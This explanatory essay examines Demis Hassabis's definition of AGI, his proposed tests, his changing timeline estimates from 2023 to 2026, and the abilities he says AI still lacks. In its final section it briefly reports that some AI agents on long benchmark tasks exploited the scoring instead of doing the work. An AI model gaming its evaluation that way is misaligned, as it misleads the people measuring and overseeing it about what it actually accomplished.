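# Demis Hassabis's AGI timeline estimates and the breakthroughs he says remain

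## What Hassabis means by AGI and how he would test for it

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind and led it until August 2026. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, rather than one that does a single task well. Hassabis has given public estimates of when AGI will arrive since 2023, and the dates have drawn nearer over time. He also lists abilities that current systems lack, and he thinks the field probably needs one or two big new ideas to supply them. Researchers and companies use "AGI" in several senses, so an estimated date means little unless readers know which sense the speaker intends.

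Hassabis began by programming AI for computer games, including *Theme Park*, and studied computer science at Cambridge. He then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, on memory and imagination. In a published conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, he recalls thinking of himself as an engineer until the doctorate made him a scientist (Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and the founders thought of AGI as a roughly twenty-year project, which would end around 2030. Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind's best-known systems are AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

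On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis told staff in a note that he believed AGI was close at hand. He made most of his forecasts while leading a laboratory that was racing to build AGI, and the latest as a senior officer of the same company.

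### Foundation models, scaling and context windows

A foundation model, such as Gemini, is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The network amounts to a very long list of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives it an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares its prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. After enough repetitions, the network has learned grammar and a good deal about the world. When training ends, the numbers normally stop changing.

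Scaling means improving models by putting more resources into known methods. In *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Hassabis described three kinds of scaling in progress at once. Developers put more computing power and data into pre-training, the long first phase of training on broad data, and into post-training, which shapes the model for its uses. They also give the finished model more computing time to work on each answer.

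The context window is the limited amount of text, images or video that a model can process at once. A user can put a diary or a company's files into it, and the model can use them while they are there, but the underlying network does not change. Hassabis regards this as a shallow substitute for learning. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that he would want a personal assistant's underlying model to change over time.

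### The definition

In that interview, recorded at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", stressing the word "all". The system would have to come up with an important conjecture or a theory of physics on the scale of general relativity, not just solve a hard equation or prove someone else's conjecture. In the arts, it would have to start a new genre, as Picasso or Mozart did, rather than produce a skilled pastiche. He had given nearly the same definition to Kantrowitz (2025) a year earlier, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, where he described inventing hypotheses as a long-standing benchmark.

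Hassabis takes the human brain as the standard because it is the only proof we have that general intelligence can exist. Brains that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to produce telescopes, jets and computers, so their range is very wide. He told Manyika that we cannot be sure a system is fully general until it matches everything we know human brains can do. On this argument, matching the brain would be very good evidence of generality, but it leaves open whether a system could fall short of the brain in places and still be general in some useful sense.

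Hassabis also draws on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm, given unlimited time and memory. He regards the brain as a biological approximation to one, so in principle it could learn anything computable. The comparison is weaker than it seems, since an ordinary laptop also approximates a Turing machine and isn't considered intelligent. The ability to learn separates the brain from the laptop, and Hassabis himself defines "general" as being able to learn new knowledge in any domain. He doesn't insist on a single neural network, and would accept a hybrid that joins a network to other methods, as AlphaGo joined one to a search through possible moves.

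A system can be brilliant in many fields and still fail this definition. Hassabis calls present models jagged because they are very strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others, often easier ones. He gave Manyika the example of a model that solves Mathematical Olympiad problems but gets elementary mathematics wrong when the question is worded slightly differently. A human mathematician who could solve the Olympiad problems would not make those elementary mistakes. Hassabis takes such gaps as evidence that the system has a collection of skills rather than the one general ability a person has, and he wants a system to perform consistently across tasks before he will call it AGI.

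### The tests

Hassabis has described his tests piecemeal, but together they form a procedure. In the conversation with Manyika, he said a system would first need to show several clear cases of invention, such as new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians agree is deeply meaningful, to be a candidate for AGI. An exhaustive search for flaws would follow.

The best known of the invention tests is known as the Einstein test. Developers would train a model only on what people had written before some date early in Einstein's career, and see whether it could reach his results. Hassabis has varied the details. To Fridman he proposed a cut-off of 1900, with both special and general relativity as the goal. To Manyika he proposed 1910 and general relativity alone, which is easier in one respect, because the model could read Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. The Chinese-language report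 *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version from February 2026, in which the model has the science from before 1901 and must derive the results of Einstein's 1905 papers, including those on the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion. Small shifts in the date matter because Max Planck presented the quantum hypothesis, which Einstein used to explain the photoelectric effect, in December 1900. The model would have it if the cut-off were the end of that year, but not if it were the beginning.

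A pass would be strong evidence that a model can make a conceptual leap and not merely recombine what later textbooks contain. The test would also be fairly easy to mark, since physicists know the answer. But an experimenter who knows the answer can do part of Einstein's work for the model, either by asking it to reconcile mechanics with the behaviour of light or by sampling ten thousand answers and picking the one that looks like relativity. Hassabis himself holds that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. Old texts may also carry modern introductions and notes that reveal the result. A failure would be ambiguous because far less text survives from before 1900 than modern developers train on, so the model might lack enough data. The test also covers only one science, which is why Hassabis asks for several such feats in different domains.

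Another of his tests is to have a system invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 in its second game against Lee, was so unlikely that it startled human experts, and it helped win the game, but it was a new strategy within rules that people had made. Inventing a game is harder because the instruction is so vague. Hassabis told Fridman that current systems do well on a precisely specified goal, such as multiplying matrices faster, but could not narrow "invent a game as good as Go" down to something tractable. Passing the test would show that a system could do that narrowing for itself. A pass would be hard to judge, because Go earned its reputation over many centuries of play and no panel could establish comparable depth in a few weeks. If a system produced thousands of games and people selected the best, people would again be supplying the taste.

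Fridman asked whether even expert humans might miss a real breakthrough. Hassabis answered with an analogy to chess. He might not find a move that Garry Kasparov or Magnus Carlsen would play, but they could explain afterwards why it was good, and he would understand to some degree. He expects the best scientists to be in a similar position with an AGI, and he considers the ability to explain things simply part of intelligence. The analogy is weaker for new physics, because a theory may have to wait years for an experiment to test it, whereas the result of a chess game shows whether a strategy worked.

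The search for flaws has two parts. One is what Hassabis calls a brute-force test, a battery of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans are known to be able to do. It is meant to expose inconsistent performance, so a good average would not be enough. Even a battery this large could mislead, because developers can train towards any fixed set of tasks, and the training data may already contain many of the items or close variants of them. According to 程, Hassabis makes a similar complaint about the industry's current benchmarks, which he sees as rewarding narrow optimisation. His own battery would need new or secret items to avoid the same problem.

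In the other part of the test, a few hundred of the world's leading experts, "the Terence Taos of each subject area", would spend a month or two looking for an obvious flaw in the system. (Tao is often ranked among the best living mathematicians.) If they found none, Hassabis would be fairly confident that the system was general. This is probably the more probing of the two checks, because experts can follow up on a suspicious answer, which a fixed set of tests doesn't allow. But two months may be too short to reveal whether a system can learn a profession or carry out a plan over several years, and Hassabis counts lasting learning and long-term planning among the missing abilities.

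Fridman objected that people quickly take marvels for granted. Within weeks, he said, the experts would stop noticing everything the system did well and focus on the one thing it did badly. Humans would also fail by that standard, and he gave his own halting speech as an example. Hassabis agreed that rare, striking achievements matter alongside the blanket testing, but this does not quite answer the objection. "Obvious flaw" is undefined, and every mind has flaws that could count as obvious. One fix would be to give human specialists the same tests and count only the failures that a competent person would not make. Without some such baseline, the panel could keep rejecting systems indefinitely.

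In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he would add physical intelligence to the cognitive abilities AGI requires. He meant the control of a body that elite athletes show, and he said robotics was still "way off" it. None of the tests above would measure this. The addition also affects how to read his forecasts, because the five-to-ten-year estimate he gave in that interview was for AGI that includes physical intelligence.

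### Other definitions, other dates

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* traces how the term's meaning has changed and separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is, which people now tend to confuse. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Two senior people at Google can therefore differ by several years on when AGI arrives without disagreeing about what the technology can do.

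OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI differently. Its charter, as quoted by Hanna and Bender (2025) in *The Myth of AGI*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition without producing a new theory of physics, since very few jobs require one. Hanna and Bender consider the term vague and think its definitions mostly suit the economic interests of the people offering them.

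Late in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by" and turn to superintelligence. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him suggesting a definition of superintelligence as a system that could do a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person could, even one helped by AI. Hassabis rejected the proposal when Kantrowitz put it to him, saying that AGI should not be "turned into a marketing term for commercial gain" and that there had always been a scientific definition. The history Musser gives does not support that last claim, at least if Hassabis meant a single definition shared by the field. His own definition has stayed much the same, apart from the physical clause. He also has a commercial interest, since Google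 competes with OpenAI.

Kantrowitz then objected that a system able to do everything on Hassabis's list would be a superintelligence. "Of course not", Hassabis replied, because Einstein and Feynman came up with new theories using ordinary human brains. He reserves the word superintelligence for what no human brain could do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites. This answer works for each ability separately but less well for all of them together, because no one has ever been Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete at once, and a system that was would surpass every individual who has lived. Hassabis's standard is in effect everything that human brains have been able to do, combined in one system. That standard is coherent, but it is much higher than most people would expect from the phrase "human-level AI", and a system might transform the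 economy well before meeting it.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than Altman on 3 September 2026, when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, says OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, a definition that is looser than the charter's and harder to check. Brockman said, "I think we're there," but Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether this was a formal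 declaration. Brockman named no test that Astra had passed and earlier models had failed.

Brockman's statement therefore does not show that AGI in Hassabis's sense had arrived. Ben Goertzel was one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI long before the large companies did. He has used Astra and told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

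## Putting his estimates from 2023 to 2026 on one calendar

Hassabis usually gives his estimates as a number of years from the day he is speaking, which makes them hard to compare. "Five years" meant 2030 when he said it in July 2025 and 2031 when he said it in April 2026. Converting each estimate into a date window, the calendar period it covers, makes them easier to compare. For example, "three to five years" in January 2025 becomes January 2028 to January 2030.

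### The record

Transcripts exist for about half of the estimates. In *Demis Hassabis*, a February 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him for a timeline. Hassabis declined to give specific numbers because there were too many unknowns, and said only that he wouldn't be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade". Three more estimates come from his interviews with Kantrowitz in January 2025 and January 2026 and with Fridman in July 2025. Another comes from an April 2026 interview on the investment podcast 20VC, whose transcript is also titled *Demis Hassabis*. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* also quotes that estimate.

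Hassabis spoke at Stanford's business school in the week of 19 May 2026, although McDowell (2026) published the transcript on 18 June. In it the host, Jonathan Levin, mentions that "earlier this week" Hassabis had described humanity as standing in the foothills of the singularity. Semafor places that remark on the Tuesday of Google's I/O developer conference, which was 19 May. Hassabis gave the interview in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* at about the same time, so the two are best treated as one estimate given twice. The software-generated Stanford transcript gives the year as "20, 30", but Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* has the phrase correctly, as "2030 plus or minus a year".

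The other estimates come from news reports. Bove's *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (2023) quotes the earliest of these, which Hassabis gave at a Wall Street Journal conference. Straight Arrow's *AI matching human intelligence ‘five to ten years away’* and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* both cover a London briefing in March 2025. The first dates it to 17 March, and the second draws on CNBC's account. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes an essay Hassabis posted on X in July 2026.

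Hassabis gave his latest estimate, two to three years, in an interview with Ben Cohen for the Wall Street Journal's magazine. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reported it on 21 October 2026, and *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) converted it to 2028 or 2029. Many other outlets repeated the number, but all relied on that interview. Hassabis had given no newer estimate by early December.

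The February 2026 estimate of five to eight years has the weakest sourcing, so it appears below without a quotation, and no argument here depends on it. Entries without quotation marks are paraphrases.

| Date | Occasion | What he said | Date window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | Wall Street Journal conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | By May 2033 | Bove |
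| February 2024 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | "within the next decade" | By February 2034 | Patel |
| January 2025 | Interview at DeepMind's London offices | "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| 17 March 2025 | Briefing in London | First forms to emerge in five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 | The Decoder |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman's podcast | "sort of 50% chance", "by 2030 let's say" | Even odds by mid-2030 | Fridman |
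| January 2026 | Interview at Davos | "five to ten years away" | January 2031 to January 2036 | Kantrowitz |
| February 2026 | Unconfirmed | Five to eight years | February 2031 to February 2034 | None firm |
| April 2026 | 20VC podcast | "very good chance" within five years | Probably by April 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | Interview after Google I/O | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 to 2030 | Axios |
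| May 2026, published 18 June | Stanford business school | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| July 2026 | Essay on X | "probably only a few short years away" | No years given | TechRadar |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal magazine | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Hunt |

Another estimate, 2 to 5 years, lacks a firm source. *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a mid-2026 piece in the newsletter The AI Corner, credits it to a Semafor interview. The range would fit his May estimates, though it starts earlier.

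### Later, then sooner

Hassabis's AGI estimate moved later in early 2025. In January he expected AGI between 2028 and 2030, but about two months later he gave a range of 2030 to 2035. The shift may be even larger than the dates suggest, because the March estimate was for the first forms of AGI, which should emerge before full AGI.

Loose speech may explain much of this. Kantrowitz had just suggested "a couple years", and Hassabis replied with a longer figure. In March he was stressing how much research remained. Someone with a wide range of possible dates in mind can mention the early ones on one occasion and the late ones on another. But readers can't tell loose speech from a change of mind, and neither outlet that covered the briefing reports a reason for the later dates.

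Hassabis's July 2025 estimate of even odds by mid-2030 falls between those two. In January 2026 he moved the window later again, to 2031 at the earliest, and in the spring he moved it back to around 2030. The October 2026 window lies entirely inside the January 2025 one, so someone who had heard only those two estimates would think he had kept the same forecast for 21 months and made it more precise.

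Most of the apparent acceleration therefore happened within 2026. The midpoint of his range moved from the summer of 2033 in January to the spring of 2029 in October, more than four years earlier. Some of that shift may come from a different definition of AGI. In January he counted physical intelligence as part of AGI, while 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) describes the AGI of the October interview as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Leaving out physical intelligence would make the estimate earlier even if he had changed his mind about nothing else, but it is unclear how much of the four years this explains.

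The estimates have also become testable sooner. The one-year window could be proved wrong by the end of 2029, whereas "within the next decade" could not have been proved wrong before 2034. Hassabis has not said how probable he thinks the one-year window is.

### How the estimates get misread

In March 2025 and again in January 2026, Hassabis said AGI was "five to ten years" away, so the second window starts and ends ten months later than the first. If he repeated the estimate every year, the predicted date would never get any closer. Hassabis knows the problem, and joked to Patel that twenty-year projects are usually always twenty years away. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* misreported the January 2026 range as five to ten years "at the earliest". He had said only that AGI was five to ten years away, and adding "at the earliest" makes even ten years sound optimistic.

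People also confuse a 50% point with a deadline or a range. When Fridman said Hassabis had estimated AGI "by 2030", Hassabis corrected him and put the chance at about 50%, which makes AGI about as likely to come after 2030 as before it. A range such as "five to ten years" gives the dates he expects, but not the probability he leaves outside them. The odds and the range can conflict. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by mid-2030, at least half of the probability lies before January 2031, when the range he gave in January 2026 begins. So that range can't restate his July 2025 odds unless he meant it very loosely or the physical requirement made the difference. The "by 2030" in Business Chief's headline similarly drops the later year from "2030 plus or minus a year".

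Some of Hassabis's estimates are also for something short of full AGI. At the London briefing he was talking about its first forms, and with Patel about "AGI-like" systems. Either could appear years before a system that passes the expert examination he has in mind. In May 2023 he predicted "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" and, separately, human-level AI within perhaps a decade. The first prediction has arguably come true, but that is little evidence for the second.

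Headlines often rest on a single remark. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, presented a comment from that summer about spreading into the galaxy "beginning in 2030" as a five-year forecast. A month later, Hassabis gave Fridman no better than even odds that AGI would exist by 2030. The 24matins headline likewise dates AGI "from 2028", the earliest year in the range.

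The October coverage also oversimplified how his estimates changed. According to 程, Hassabis long estimated at least five to ten years, shortened that to three to five at the start of 2026, and then to two to three. This omits that he was already saying three to five years in January 2025, and it is wrong about the start of 2026, when he was saying five to ten. These articles may have converted the Stanford estimate to get the "three to five" they give as his previous position, since 2029 was about three years away in May 2026 and 2031 about five. 澎湃新闻 quotes him at Stanford as saying "three to five years, with an error of no more than one year", which counts his margin of error twice.

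### The twenty-year estimate of 2010

Hassabis often says that he is on schedule with the founders' twenty-year plan. Shane Legg wrote blog posts around 2010 that extrapolated growth in computing power and progress in algorithms. Hassabis told Patel in 2024 that the project was on track. When the 20VC interviewer asked in April 2026 whether his view had changed, he answered "Not really" and said they were "pretty much on track".

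The Stanford estimate is centred exactly on 2030, when the twenty years end, and the even odds he gave Fridman also fit. The January 2025 window closes just as 2030 begins, and the March 2025 window opens two months into that year, so both are compatible with 2030 if "about twenty years" is read loosely. But in January 2026, three months before he said that his view had not really changed, Hassabis gave a range that began after 2030 and ended in 2036. His October estimate doesn't match either, because it puts AGI in 2028 or 2029.

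So 2030 is a fair summary of his estimates, but they have varied much more than he suggests. Saying that the project is "on track" also adds little evidence. Without an agreed measure of how far away AGI is, it only repeats the forecast that the project will finish on time.

The hardware part of the 2010 reasoning can be checked separately. Hassabis told Patel that Legg had compared the growth of computing power with a very rough count of the brain's neurons and synapses, and that by 2024 large models had reached about the right order of magnitude. If so, the hardware arrived roughly when Legg expected. This supports his extrapolation of computing power, but it can't show that this much computing power is enough for general intelligence. The founders deserve some credit for the forecast. Very few people were working on AGI in 2010, and in sixteen years the time remaining on Hassabis's estimate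 has fallen from twenty years to about three, whereas the predicted dates in many long-range technology forecasts keep getting later.

### Passing time and changes of view

A forecaster's estimates get shorter as the predicted date approaches, even if the date never changes. Mid-2030 was five years away when Hassabis spoke to Fridman and a little under four years away in October 2026, so a drop from "five years" to "four" would not have shown a change in his forecast. His estimate fell to two or three years, which is more than the passage of time accounts for.

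A simple model shows how much larger. The following is illustrative arithmetic and not a calculation that Hassabis has published. Suppose that AGI has the same chance, *p*, of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived already. Even odds over five years mean that the chance of five years without AGI is one half:

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.5, so *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.13

That is about 13% a year. By December 2026, nearly a year and a half of the five had passed without AGI in his sense, which left about 3.6 years until mid-2030. At the same yearly rate, the chance of AGI in the time remaining is

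1 − 0.87^3.6 ≈ 0.39

Someone whose view had not changed since July 2025 would thus have lowered the odds of AGI by mid-2030 from 50% to about 39%. The 50% date would have moved to December 2031, because at a constant rate it is always five years away.

The same rate gives only about a 34% chance of AGI within three years of October 2026. If "two to three years" means at least a 50% chance of AGI by October 2029, the yearly chance must be about 21% or more, which is a substantial change in his view.

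The chance of reaching AGI in any given month probably rises as researchers find the missing pieces, rather than staying constant. If Hassabis saw almost no chance in July 2025 of AGI before 2027, he would have learned very little from the months without AGI since then, and the odds for mid-2030 would still be close to 50%. Even so, his October window closes nine months before mid-2030, so he must still have moved the date earlier. Alternatively, he may consider "two to three years" plausible but less likely than not, in which case the revision could be small. Only the July 2025 estimate in the table comes with a percentage.

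### Why he moved the date in 2026

The main reason he gives is that agents have begun to work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, rather than only answering a question. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that agents and tool use had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows" in 2026, though it was still early. Several developments he had expected later were arriving together, and their combined effect changed his mind. He told Axios that one could see agents "really happening now" and imagine what they would be like in another year.

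Axios reports that his estimate of four years or less also reflected a growing belief that the industry had found the right technical path. There were signs of this belief before May. In January he told Kantrowitz that developers could still get more out of existing designs and data, and in April he said on 20VC that most areas were further ahead than he had expected, citing video generation and interactive simulated worlds. He was more guarded about scaling, saying that its returns were still substantial but somewhat smaller than at the start.

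Agents could also bring AGI sooner by speeding up research. Hassabis described to Axios a "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive, but said that systems were not yet improving on their own. This is a good reason to expect faster progress than in 2025 if engineering is what holds the field back. It helps less if the field lacks a key idea, although faster experiments would let researchers test more ideas. In April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, partly because researchers need a lot of it to test new algorithms at a realistic scale, and more productive engineers do not remove that limit.

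These reasons explain the move back to around 2030 in May better than the further move to 2028 or 2029 in October. Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal "It's soon" (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*), and InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) quotes him as saying that his forecasts keep moving closer to the present, but he gives no cause in either remark. 澎湃新闻 connects the revision to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to start its first human trial by the end of the year. That is weak support, since a specialised system can excel at designing drugs without bringing general intelligence any closer.

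A fear that society is unprepared would also give Hassabis a reason to mention the early end of his range. He told Axios that he had chosen some of his terms, which he called "a little bit provocative", partly to make governments and economists prepare with more urgency. However, he was talking about phrases like the "foothills of the singularity", not about the year, and he told Semafor that he had wanted to be authentic about what he was thinking.

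Useful agents are better evidence for some parts of his definition than for others. They show that a system can stay with a task through many steps, which bears on planning, and they make unreliability easier to measure. They do not show that a model can keep learning after training or invent a theory. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the leading laboratories could see "what extra things are needed" and were still working on them.

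## Checking the capabilities he says are missing

Hassabis's list of "extra things" has changed over time. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that models lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. A year later he gave Kantrowitz a list that started with continual learning, then better memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. He also thought world models were essential. Plain "reasoning" was no longer on the list, presumably because models that work through a problem before answering had improved so much. In April 2026, according to The Decoder, he named continual learning, long-term planning, memory and consistency.

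Part of the change may only be in his wording. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" to mean continual learning. Coverage of his October forecast repeated the same obstacles, but 24matins took them from a talk he gave in April, so they are weak evidence of what he thought was missing when he cut his estimate to two to three years.

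### Continual learning

Unlike people, a released model does not get better at a job by doing it, because its weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) stay as training left them. Developers keep them fixed because each weight contributes to many skills, so an adjustment that improves a model's knowledge of French law can damage its arithmetic. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, traces its discovery to 1989, when researchers showed that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first. Mixing the old data with the new prevents much of the forgetting but requires another expensive training run.

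Hassabis has worked on the problem himself. He is one of fourteen authors of *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), which *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) cites among the earlier research. The method estimates how important each weight was to an old task, A, and makes it costly to change the important ones while the network learns a new task, B. Training minimises

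*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where *L*_B is the error on the new task, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight *i* after the old task, *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the protection. Unimportant weights can move freely. This works for a short series of tasks, but every task leaves fewer weights free for the next.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), thinks the problem is much easier to solve. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backprop algorithm. He has a stake in being right because he co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that keep learning. Oak Lab has not yet built the trillion-parameter system it is aiming for.

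Hassabis's example of success is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. It started with random play. A network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search through possible continuations improved on those suggestions. The program then adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and the final results, and played again with the stronger network. It could repeat this millions of times because the rules never changed and every game ended with a clear result. An assistant in an office has neither fixed rules nor clear results to learn from. Hassabis told Kantrowitz it "remains to be seen" whether such techniques will work in the messy real world.

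Companies currently personalise assistants mainly by putting the user's data in the context window. Google released such a feature, Personal Intelligence, in January 2026, and Hassabis called it "baby steps". Hernández-Lobato (2026) notes in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* that the model has to re-read this data at every request and discards it afterwards. He proposes a second network that would turn live data into temporary changes to the model's weights, and describes how to test this method against using the context window.

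*Continual Learning Exam* has a compact way of expressing the difference:

(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for notes and other records outside the model, *e* for new experience and *U* for the procedure that updates the weights and records. Today's agents change only *s*, but Hassabis wants θ to change too. The clearest sign of success would be a released model that, after months of work and with its notes deleted, performed better than it did on its first day and kept its older skills.

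The exam tests learning through notes. It has 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments from the same job, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, with one retry allowed. These scores are weak evidence of learning, because a system could get similar ones without improving along the way. With a constant three-in-four chance of passing each assignment it reached, it would pass about 46% of the assignments and finish about 24% of the tasks (0.75⁵).

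Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, isolate learning better. They run each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once without, and calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement without any change to its weights. The tests did not include methods that update weights, and the newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, dates from April 2026.

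Such methods do exist in the laboratory. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, a set of graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model diagnosed a failure and edited the weights behind it, which raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. The gain lasts, and it needed no training run. But each edit replaced the previous one, so the model was correcting a fault rather than accumulating experience. Continual learning also requires a model to improve its weights repeatedly from ordinary use, without forgetting what it has already learned.

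### Memory

Hassabis uses "memory" to mean keeping what matters and finding it when needed. A longer context window only increases how much a model can keep. "Don't store everything, just store the important things," he told Kantrowitz, adding that the brain works this way.

Hassabis draws a comparison with sleep, when the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories, replays patterns of activity from the day. This appears to help the brain fit new knowledge into what it already holds. In an interview published in Chinese as 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he suggested that AI might need a similar stage of consolidation. He said only a small part of incoming information has real value, so putting all of it in a long context window is wasteful. The difficulty is to extract the useful part and combine it with existing knowledge without overwriting that knowledge, which makes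 memory and continual learning almost the same problem.

DeepMind borrowed from this biology early on. Hassabis told Patel in *Demis Hassabis* that neuroscience had inspired experience replay, which the company's Atari-playing program used. The program stored moments from past games and trained on them repeatedly, so that learning from recent play did not overwrite what it had learned earlier. But it picked those moments at random, and how to choose them well remains unsolved.

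Selective memory was still weak in the systems Asawa and colleagues tested. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure names for its tables and columns. It gets a higher score for using fewer queries, so remembering what the names mean helps. Halfway through, the names change, which makes some of those memories wrong. The researchers often saw systems repeat early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

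Across the benchmark's six tasks, models generally did better with their full history than with a selection from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with its full history but 18.2% when it had to maintain a notepad. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history. A memory system called Mem0 matched that, but another, ACE, gained only 8.6% at more than three times the cost. This does not refute Hassabis's point, because the sequences were only tens of problems long and a full history was still practical. No context window would hold a decade of someone's working life. A system would demonstrate good memory if, over that kind of span, it beat the full history with a much smaller store and dropped facts once they were out of date.

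### Long-term planning

Hassabis's example of long-term planning is a student who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. The student has to divide a distant goal into years, courses and evenings of work, and revise the plan if they fail an exam. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that people do this "quite effortlessly", while current systems can plan only over short periods.

The standard measurement comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve for each model that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a twelve-hour horizon has even odds on a task that would take an expert twelve hours, though the model itself may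 need much less time.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimates that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days, and puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As of October it had published no horizons for several newer models, so the figures understate what agents could do by the end of the year.

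Results for the longest tasks are uncertain for other reasons too. Metavert notes that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate because the agent had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. METR (2026) also estimated that correcting for errors in the human task times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

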